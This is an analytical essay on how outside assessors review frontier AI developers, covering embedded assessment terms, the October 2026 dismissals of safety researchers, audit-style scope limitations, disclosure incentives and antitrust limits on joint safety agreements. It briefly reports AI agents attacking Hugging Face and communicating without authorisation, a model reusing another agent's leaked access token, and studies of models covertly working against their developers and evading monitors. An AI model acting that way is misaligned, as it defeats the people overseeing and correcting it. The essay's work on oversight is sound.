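An assessor cannot judge a developer by its best-known model alone, even if thorough testing finds that model safe. The developer may have a more capable model that it uses only internally, or an older one that it no longer monitors closely. An older model is a likely target for weight theft. If it could still help a criminal group and its weights are on a poorly guarded server, the group has no reason to attack the best-known model.

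The tested model may also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's playbook calls the exact system and test conditions, including tools, safeguards and computing budget, the "configuration". These can change the result a great deal. In a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. An assessor who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what the model could do for customers who paid for more tokens. Loosening a filter or connecting a new tool can also make a finding out of date.

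Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a developer might encrypt its stored weights and have a diagnostic program that copies a server's memory to disk when something crashes. One reviewer tests the encryption and passes it. Another tests the diagnostic program on an ordinary server and finds nothing wrong. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so if staff install the program on the servers that run it, a crash writes a readable copy of the weights to disk. Neither reviewer made an error, but they missed this problem because nobody examined the encryption and the program together.

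Groups of AI agents raise the same difficulty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated with one another without authorisation, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, later said that good ways to oversee many agents working together were lacking (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

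Finally, a developer can have a well-protected public interface and weak internal security. If a tester spends weeks failing to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, that is decent evidence about the chatbot's filters, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. Anthropic's public products, for example, had working filters during the eleven months when the filters on its contractor platforms were off.

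### Working inside the company

An assessor can test adherence properly only with the company's records. If a framework promises to monitor every training run, an outsider can read the promise but can't compare the list of runs with the monitoring records to find any that weren't monitored. Interviews help the assessor decide where to look. The invented developer's security team could have discussed its access policy for months without mentioning the 14 accounts that never expire, but an engineer who had tried to set an end date would know about them.

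OpenAI announced embedded assessment agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its staff and internal systems. The terms differed between the four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged incidents | OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to and can withhold material on technical, security or commercial grounds |
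| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | The first phase covers one run, and the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
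| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own tools to analyse the models' internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, and the public terms are vague |

METR could use its monitoring records to check whether OpenAI's monitors worked throughout the run it is studying. This check is valuable because the monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR can choose its own priorities within the run, and it has a preliminary agreement to assess the monitors further. As announced, none of the four engagements covers the protection of model weights.

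Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a developer can influence an assessor's conclusion without changing its wording. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may disclose these restrictions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the arrangement.

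Transluce accepted a stricter rule for unreleased models. It will examine at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models that outsiders know least about. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, which makes the restriction less harmful if the committee reads them critically and acts on them.

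*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. This is standard and sensible for security weaknesses, but it needs a deadline, because otherwise a developer could delay publication by being slow to fix a problem.

### Is this employee-like access?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Safety researchers quickly objected that the November terms fell short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's terms require the assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them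 and is not on the approved list.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI's own announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessment but includes no promise of employee-like access.

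The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees, but still welcomes credible assessors doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

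Whether the access is good enough depends on the claim. Apollo wants to know, among other things, whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its safeguards, which it can study with selected models and transcripts. It also wants to know whether any model has made such an attempt during internal use. A complete answer would need records of all internal use and staff who felt free to mention odd incidents, so a finding of no attempts should carry much less weight.

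Time also limits the work. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Four months is much better, but a team of six could still have access to more material than it has time to understand.

### The October dismissals

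In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him which communication was at fault or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

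Balesni said OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three dismissed employees wrote in a published letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to other staff not to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

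OpenAI gives a different account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. They declined to give details, saying that employment matters are private, and said that OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It did announce the four agreements five weeks later.

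The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot fairly publish, and a company that lets outsiders in needs to enforce rules on confidential information. But the effect on assessors doesn't depend entirely on who is right. CNBC (2026) reported Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is easy to believe, because staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs, that two of them blame their contact with assessors, and that the company will not say exactly what they did wrong.

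The list of employees approved to talk to assessors might help a little, since it gives them explicit permission. It probably makes everyone else more cautious, including anyone who has noticed a problem that managers have missed. OpenAI could reduce that caution by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an assessor. Assessors could also ask each person privately whether they felt free to answer, and report how many did not.

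### How much a clean result is worth

The effect of restricted access is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a developer made 400 safety decisions in a year and that 5 per cent of them, or 20, breached its framework. An assessor draws 20 of the records at random. The chance that every one of them is sound is about 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

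The assessor would need about 59 records to raise that to 95 per cent. An assessor should not conclude from a clean sample of 20 that breaches are rare, because a breach rate of 14 per cent would still produce such a sample about one time in twenty.

This calculation assumes that the assessor recognises every breach in the records. If the records contain so little detail that the assessor would notice only half of the breaches, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 records falls to about 40 per cent. The sample also excludes decisions that nobody wrote down.

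It also assumes that the assessor chooses the records. If the developer chooses them, neither the 64 nor the 95 per cent figure holds. In this example, the developer's staff have 380 sound decisions and can hand over 20, or 59, without including a breach. This can happen even if they don't intend to deceive anyone, because most people asked for good examples would choose decisions with complete paperwork, and those are probably the decisions in which staff followed the rules. The assessor can then conclude only that the developer sometimes follows its framework.

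The same reasoning applies to a whole review. Suppose that readers initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has breached its framework, and that reviews wrongly report a breach in 5 per cent of sound cases. If a review with limited access detects 40 per cent of real breaches, it misses the other 60 per cent. The chance of a breach after a clean report is

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 21%.

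If a review with better access detects 90 per cent of breaches, the same calculation gives about 4 per cent. A board should take a good deal of reassurance from this review and barely any from the one with less access, even though both reports might contain the sentence "we found no breach".

If the limited review does report a breach, the probability that there is one rises from 30 to about 77 per cent. If the better review reports one, it rises to about 89 per cent. A weak review can therefore be useful, provided that readers take a reported breach seriously and give little weight to a finding of no breach. If a review could detect only 5 per cent of breaches, the same as its rate of false alarms, neither result would change the probability of a breach.

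These detection rates are invented, and embedded assessment is too new for anyone to estimate the real ones. An assurance level is a rough substitute because it links a conclusion to the evidence behind it, but readers still need to know what each assessor could not see.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers have some good reasons for giving assessors less access than the assessors ask for. Attackers target assessors too, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, whereas the leading developers employ thousands. A version of a model without safeguards could do harm if someone leaked it. A detailed account of how a monitoring system fails would help attackers, and possibly future models if it ended up in their training data. An assessor that works for several developers could also reveal one developer's secrets to another.

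RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, argues that controls should match the access given. Its report, which Google supported, classifies the security risks of giving third parties access, maps them to kinds of access in a matrix, and calls for a common set of access tiers. Common tiers would also help readers, because each developer and assessor currently agree between themselves what "deep access" means.

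Security is usually a better reason to control how an assessor sees material than to withhold it. Transluce's staff, for example, will work at OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides, which reduces the risk of a leak without necessarily limiting what they can read. Weight protection is especially easy to review this way, because the developer doesn't need to hand over the weights. The assessor can read access lists on the developer's premises and test the defences by trying to steal a worthless file of the same size, stored under the same controls.

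Security is a less convincing reason for limiting which employees an assessor may meet. An approved list keeps secrets from spreading, but the company could hold the interviews on site under the same confidentiality rules as any other conversation. A company could also cite security to withhold material that would embarrass it. OpenAI promised Apollo that it would not withhold data just because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But an outsider who has not seen a document can hardly tell why the company withheld it. Transluce can take disagreements about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is better than leaving the decision to the manager who refused.

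### Reporting what the assessor could not see

Financial auditors have long-established rules for missing evidence, which they call a scope limitation. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, the auditor considers how serious any undetected errors could be. If they could be material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are fairly presented "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means declining to give one and explaining why. The auditor gives an adverse opinion only after obtaining the evidence and finding errors that are both material and pervasive.

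If managers restrict access to evidence after the audit has begun, the standard requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence. If the auditor still cannot get enough evidence and the possible effects of the gap are pervasive, the auditor should resign if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

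Under AS 3105, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's equivalent standard for auditors of listed companies, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit. The standard also has two drafting rules that AI assessors could adopt. A qualification has to describe the possible effects of the gap as well as the gap itself, so that readers learn what might be wrong. And an auditor who disclaims should not list the procedures they did carry out, because the list could overshadow the fact that they reached no opinion.

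The invented developer's reviewer faced such a problem with the nine copies of the weights at the cloud provider. If independent records support the provider's inventory, the reviewer may have enough evidence for an unqualified opinion. If they don't, the opinion on whether the developer knows where every copy is should read something like this:

> On 30 June, the developer knew where every copy of the weights was, except for any copy at the cloud provider that was missing from the provider's inventory. This exception matters because a thief would need only one unlisted copy to steal the weights. We could not inspect the provider's buildings or search its storage ourselves.

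If the developer itself had refused to supply the list of 212 accounts, the reviewer would have had little basis for concluding anything about access and should have disclaimed an opinion on that outcome. Because a thief with access could defeat several other controls, the reviewer would probably also have had to disclaim an opinion on the whole commitment.

AI assessors usually respond to missing evidence by narrowing the question. For example, METR had only undertaken to assess one model, so it did not issue a disclaimer about OpenAI's safety. Narrowing the question is honest as long as the assessor states the narrow question wherever it states the conclusion. But it also lets a developer easily avoid embarrassment by refusing access to a weak area before the review starts, so that the report has no gap to disclose. An assessor should therefore report what it asked for during negotiations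 as well as what it failed to obtain later.

Transluce plans to do part of this. It plans to publish what further access it requested during the pilot, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare restrictions across developers. AEF-1 would be more useful alongside something like the auditors' rule on disclaimers, because an assessor can describe its restrictions in full and still publish a conclusion that the available evidence doesn't support.

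## When the firms under review are competitors

Comparable reports would help customers, insurers and governments choose between developers, so a developer considering a review has to consider whether it would help rivals. The review might reveal commercial secrets, publicise faults that a competitor shares but has not disclosed, or delay a release while the competitor goes ahead with its own.

### One assessor, several rivals

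Few organisations can review frontier models, so rivals often share an assessor. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its 2026 pilot also covered Google and Meta. Assessors working inside a developer learn how it trains its models and perhaps when it plans to release them. Homewood and colleagues list release schedules among the secrets a review could expose. Brundage and colleagues note that companies sharing an auditor may worry about information spillover, where knowledge about one client reaches another.

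An assessor's ordinary advice can carry information from one firm to another, even without a leak. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss experiments, it advised OpenAI on how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. An assessor who had learned a better method at a rival company would find it hard to give good advice without passing on some of that method. Clients of financial auditors seem to have the same worry. Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice*, found evidence that companies avoid sharing an auditor with rivals when they have more to lose from a spillover.

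But assessors are also more useful when they learn from several clients. For example, an assessor who had found that Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms would have known to ask OpenAI where its own monitors were off. Asking that would reveal very little about Anthropic. A sensible rule would let assessors reuse questions from one client with the next but not share the answers, though a question about an unusual training technique might reveal that a rival uses it.

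Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing three protections from other fields. All of them limit what a reviewer can find.

A clean room is an isolated room or computer system in which the assessor can examine material but not remove it. This restriction hardly hinders a review of weight protection, because the assessor can read access lists and logs there as easily as anywhere else. It is a greater problem when the assessor wants to analyse thousands of transcripts with their own software. The developer may insist on inspecting the software first, and could then learn what the tests are designed to detect.

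A clean team sees confidential material but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Companies planning a merger use clean teams to study each other's sensitive data before the deal closes. An assessor could apply the same idea by keeping anyone who has worked inside one developer off reviews of its rivals for a year. An assessor with 12 specialists and four clients would then have three specialists for each client. If only one of the 12 understood the security of model weights, the other three clients would go without that expertise.

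In a split audit, different assessors examine different parts of the company, and no outsider sees everything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows this for its Risk Reports, provided that at least one outside reviewer sees each section unredacted. The danger is that nobody examines how the parts work together, as with the encryption and the diagnostic program described earlier. It is probably better to divide the work by the secrets assessors would see than by the controls they would examine, so that one assessor sees everything about weight protection and nothing about training methods.

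Secure enclaves may eventually reduce these drawbacks. They are protected areas of a chip whose contents other software on the machine cannot read, and they could let an assessor run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems not in commercial use.

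Assessors also need to keep different developers' test systems separate. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that Irregular, a security testing firm, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet and had reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. In a separate evaluation by the AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. OpenAI reported that its model accounted for two of the 19 incidents in that evaluation and another lab's models for the rest. It did not name the lab, but a report about one company can still reveal unfavorable information about another.

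### Rankings and silence

Developers have some reason to want to rank well in public rankings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals then copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible, and a ranking could strengthen it by showing recruits and customers which companies have adopted which practices.

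A ranking can also discourage candour. Anthropic investigated its contractor platforms, published the failure it found and lowered its own earlier rating. If a rival had the same fault but never looked for it, the rival would come out ahead in a ranking based on known failures. It would be better to credit companies for how thoroughly they search, and to treat a lack of reported failures as missing information unless the company could show that it had looked.

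In theory, a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result. Grossman and Milgrom showed this separately in 1981, for sellers who cannot lie but may stay silent. Suppose reviewers score how well developers protect their model weights from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and customers assume a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, customers assume 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The average among the rest is then 25, so those above 25 publish as well. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish, so customers can assume that a silent developer scored zero.

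The argument holds only if publication and verification impose no burden. If publishing harms a developer by the equivalent of 10 points, through exposure or delay, developers scoring below 20 stay silent. Customers assume that silent developers score 10 on average, so a developer scoring 20 would gain 10 points by publishing, which only offsets the harm.

It also depends on outsiders knowing that a result exists. Suppose that a quarter of developers have had no review, perhaps because no assessor was free, and that outsiders can't tell which ones. A reviewed developer with a score below about 33 can then withhold it and pass as unreviewed. Half of the developers without a published score are unreviewed and would average 50 if reviewed, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Customers who reason perfectly will assume a score of about 33 for all of them, which is higher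 than the hidden scores.

Frontier developers are in a similar position. Outsiders usually can't see who declined a review, who stopped one halfway, or who replaced a strict assessor with a lenient one. Real customers also don't reason perfectly. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people who received no information weren't suspicious enough of the silence, and those with bad news took advantage by withholding it.

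Competition alone can't be relied on to make firms disclose. Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, studied American health insurers that could choose whether to publish quality data. The insurers used disclosure to stand out from rivals, but had less incentive to disclose in highly competitive markets.

Assessors could make silence easier to interpret by publishing a short notice at the start of each review, stating its scope and expected end date, and another if the developer ends it early. Medical journals introduced a similar rule for clinical trials in 2005, partly because companies had been leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Neither measure would identify a developer that never approached an assessor. That would require a published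 list of all the developers that ought to have had a review.

### When accepting a review puts a firm behind

The fee is probably a minor part of what a review costs a large developer. METR took nine weeks to review one section of an Anthropic report, and a company that waited that long before each release could lose customers to one that didn't. In a simple game that illustrates the problem, two developers each decide whether to accept a deep review. The numbers are invented and measure each firm's gain or loss compared with a market in which neither accepts. Firm A's result comes first in each cell.

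| | Firm B accepts | Firm B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A accepts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Firm A declines** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both firms accept review, the public trusts the industry more and each gains 1. If only A accepts, it suffers the delay and the publicity about its faults, while B takes some of its customers and also benefits from the public's greater trust.

A does better by declining, whatever B does. If B accepts, A gets 2 by declining and 1 by accepting. If B declines, A gets 0 by declining and loses 1 by accepting. B faces the same choice, so both decline and get 0, although each would get 1 if both accepted.

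A reviewed firm might earn a premium, *p*, from customers, insurers or the state. Accepting review would then give A 1 + *p* if B accepts and −1 + *p* if B declines, while declining would give A 2 and 0 in the same two cases. Accepting is therefore better for A only if *p* is greater than 1, whatever B does. A smaller premium would not change A's decision. A penalty of *p* on firms without a review would have the same effect as the premium.

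The premium also has to be available to both firms. If customers reward a firm only when it is the sole one reviewed, a premium above 1 is enough for one firm to accept review, but the other still does better by declining, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. Insurance and government purchasing rules are more promising because they can apply to every firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements and require frontier developers to hold explicit insurance for AI-related risks.

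Firms that meet repeatedly might also reach the better result without a premium. Suppose each firm accepts reviews until the other declines, then never accepts again. A firm that declines gains 2 once and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps accepting gains 1 every year. If a firm values next year's gain at a fraction *d* of this year's, continuing to accept is worth 1 ÷ (1 − *d*), which is at least the 2 it would gain by declining when *d* is at least one half. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other has declined.

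The game doesn't describe everything that has happened. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Perhaps both companies already expected a premium from recruits, customers or politicians. But developers also choose how deep a review to allow, and OpenAI's terms in November were narrower than Altman's promise. If customers reward any announcement of an outside review, a developer can get the premium for a shallow one, so the reward should depend on the assurance level.

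The two firms in the game are also equals. Homewood and colleagues point out that some review costs stay the same however small the job is, so a small developer would need a larger premium relative to its revenue than Google or Meta would.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a commitment because of what rivals do. Anthropic's current policy instead specifies when rivals' conduct obliges it to delay.

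Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was blunter, telling Time magazine that the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

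As of July 2026, the appendix covers three situations. If Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection. If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

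None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. That could easily be the most dangerous situation, and the old promise covered it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* slightly overstated the change by saying that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but an assessor can't hold a company to something it has only promised to consider.

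Other developers' texts make rivals relevant in different ways. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting.

| Developer | How rivals' conduct matters | What an assessor would need to know about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong protections | How soon each will have a highly capable model, and how good its protections are |
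| OpenAI | It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Whether that system is as dangerous, and its safeguards as weak, as OpenAI believes |
| Google DeepMind (2025 text) | Whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Which organisations have adopted similar protocols, and whether they follow them |
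| Meta | A model can reach the top risk threshold if releasing it would "uniquely enable" an attack | Whether a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible |

Before OpenAI lowers a requirement under its clause, it must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. An assessor could easily check the announcement, but the other three conditions would be difficult to check.

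Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains no such explicit permission in its definitions of risk thresholds. It measures several cyber threats against a world without frontier AI, so a rival's reckless release doesn't make Meta's model look safer. The word "uniquely" partly undoes this at the top threshold, though the model would probably still need safeguards under the threshold below. Meta also promises to protect the weights of its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and a company under competitive pressure could use "practicable" to justify weaker protection.

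Anthropic's clauses became more than hypothetical in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy uses that threshold to define a highly capable model. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because only the later one concerns future models. If Anthropic will "imminently" develop a highly capable model, whether it must delay may now depend on how close OpenAI and Google are to building one.

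An assessor inside Anthropic can't tell from Anthropic's records whether a scenario that depends on its competitors applies. METR might learn part of the answer through its work at OpenAI, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would stop it from using OpenAI's plans in a conclusion about Anthropic. Clean teams, which keep rivals' secrets separate, would also prevent this evidence from reaching the people who needed it. The assessor could report only whether Anthropic gathered the evidence reasonably available to it and drew a reasonable conclusion. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies. A government office with information from every developer could answer better, and could tell each company whether its commitment applied without revealing why.

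The case for making promises conditional is stronger for some promises than for others. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections in February but turned some stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. These recommendations include level 4 on the research institute RAND's security scale, which is meant to protect model weights against the standard operations of leading state hackers, and Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own.

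Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the first developer's weights and a 20 per cent chance of stealing the second's. The chance that they steal at least one set is about 21 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.80). Perfect security at the first developer would reduce this only to 20 per cent, which helps to explain why Anthropic wants the whole industry to improve. But if the first developer relaxed its security to match the second's, the chance would rise to 36 per cent. A rival's weak security may therefore be a reason not to spend more on security, but it isn't a reason to protect the weights less. The argument for making a commitment conditional on what rivals do is stronger for pauses, since a company that stops alone may lose its influence over how others build AI.

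Critics also object to how Anthropic made the change. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that the old policy read as unconditional and that Anthropic could have stated a condition if there was one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change openly but thinks the change makes future promises harder to trust, including promises between developers. Conditional promises depend on that trust. If two developers each promise only to be as careful as the other, both can keep the promise even if neither is careful.

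### Rivals as reviewers

Competitors have the skill to review one another and little reason to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings on 27 August. Each ran its own alignment tests through an API, with some external safeguards relaxed so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

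Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed system instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini when testers tried to bypass their safeguards. On one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

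To its credit, each company published results in which its rival sometimes did better. But the exercise was closer to black-box testing than to a review of a safety framework, because neither company examined the other's adherence to its framework, internal use of models or protection of weights. Each also knew its own models better and had largely developed its tests on them, so the comparisons may not be fair. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so criticism of GPT-4o harmed the company less than it would have a month earlier.

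Deeper access would have been hard to agree on. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A developer that let a competitor's staff inspect how it protects its model weights would reveal the weaknesses to a potential thief. Anthropic's current policy recognises this risk and suggests that developers could stop treating each other as threats to their weights only under a credible industry-wide safety regime. Two companies that expect to review each other again may also be lenient about each other's faults.

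American nuclear operators have run a much more thorough system since 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work and interviewing them. INPO then rates the plant. The chief executives of the other companies see the ratings, though the public doesn't, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

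Rees (1994) called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because nuclear operators believed that one more serious accident could close the whole industry. They also had a financial stake in one another's safety, since American law requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. The companies had few secrets to protect from one another, since most were regional monopolies whose prices were set by state regulators. INPO also worked alongside a government regulator that could shut plants down, which made it harder for a company to ignore a bad review.

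Competition doesn't necessarily ruin such a system. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety at these plants got worse, and some measures improved. But INPO and the regulator were already well established by then, and a power company couldn't win a rival's customers by copying its reactor design.

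AI developers share a milder version of the same danger, because a catastrophe at one would probably bring public anger and strict laws on all of them. But none has to pay for another's accident. Under a mutual insurance scheme, every developer could have to help pay when criminals misused a rival's stolen weights, so each would have a reason to want its rivals' security reviewed properly. Each would also have a reason to accept review itself, since the other members could make it a condition of cover.

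### Safety agreements and antitrust law

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, and this applies to developers that agree on common standards or on accepting the same reviews. A safety purpose isn't a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

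Rivals can also misuse a safety standard. People connected with a maker of boiler safety devices used their positions in an engineering society to obtain a letter implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable. A group of large AI developers could do something similar by writing a review standard that only companies with large compliance departments could meet.

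Competing firms could also agree to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. If AI developers agreed that none of them would protect model weights beyond a certain level, they would run the same legal risk, and the public would be less safe.

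Companies manage these risks mainly by limiting what they share and agree on. Lawyers approve the agenda for joint meetings and keep prices, customers and release dates off it. An independent body collects sensitive data and returns only combined figures. Anyone affected can take part in writing a standard, which sets a minimum that members can exceed, and each company decides for itself whether to adopt it. A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body can owe if it notifies the authorities of its work, but doesn't extend that protection to the companies taking part. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments limits these risks by describing members' practices without prescribing standards.

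An agreement to use the same indicators for weight protection would probably be safe under such rules. An agreement that nobody releases a model until an assessor has finished is riskier, because it controls when products reach the market. A private agreement to slow AI development would be riskier still, because it would limit output, as cartels do. Amodei proposes that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and he now wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators and speed limits. A law requiring every developer to accept review would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than agreeing with one another. It would also change the two-firm game, since neither firm could gain by declining review.

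## Who appoints, pays and supervises the assessor

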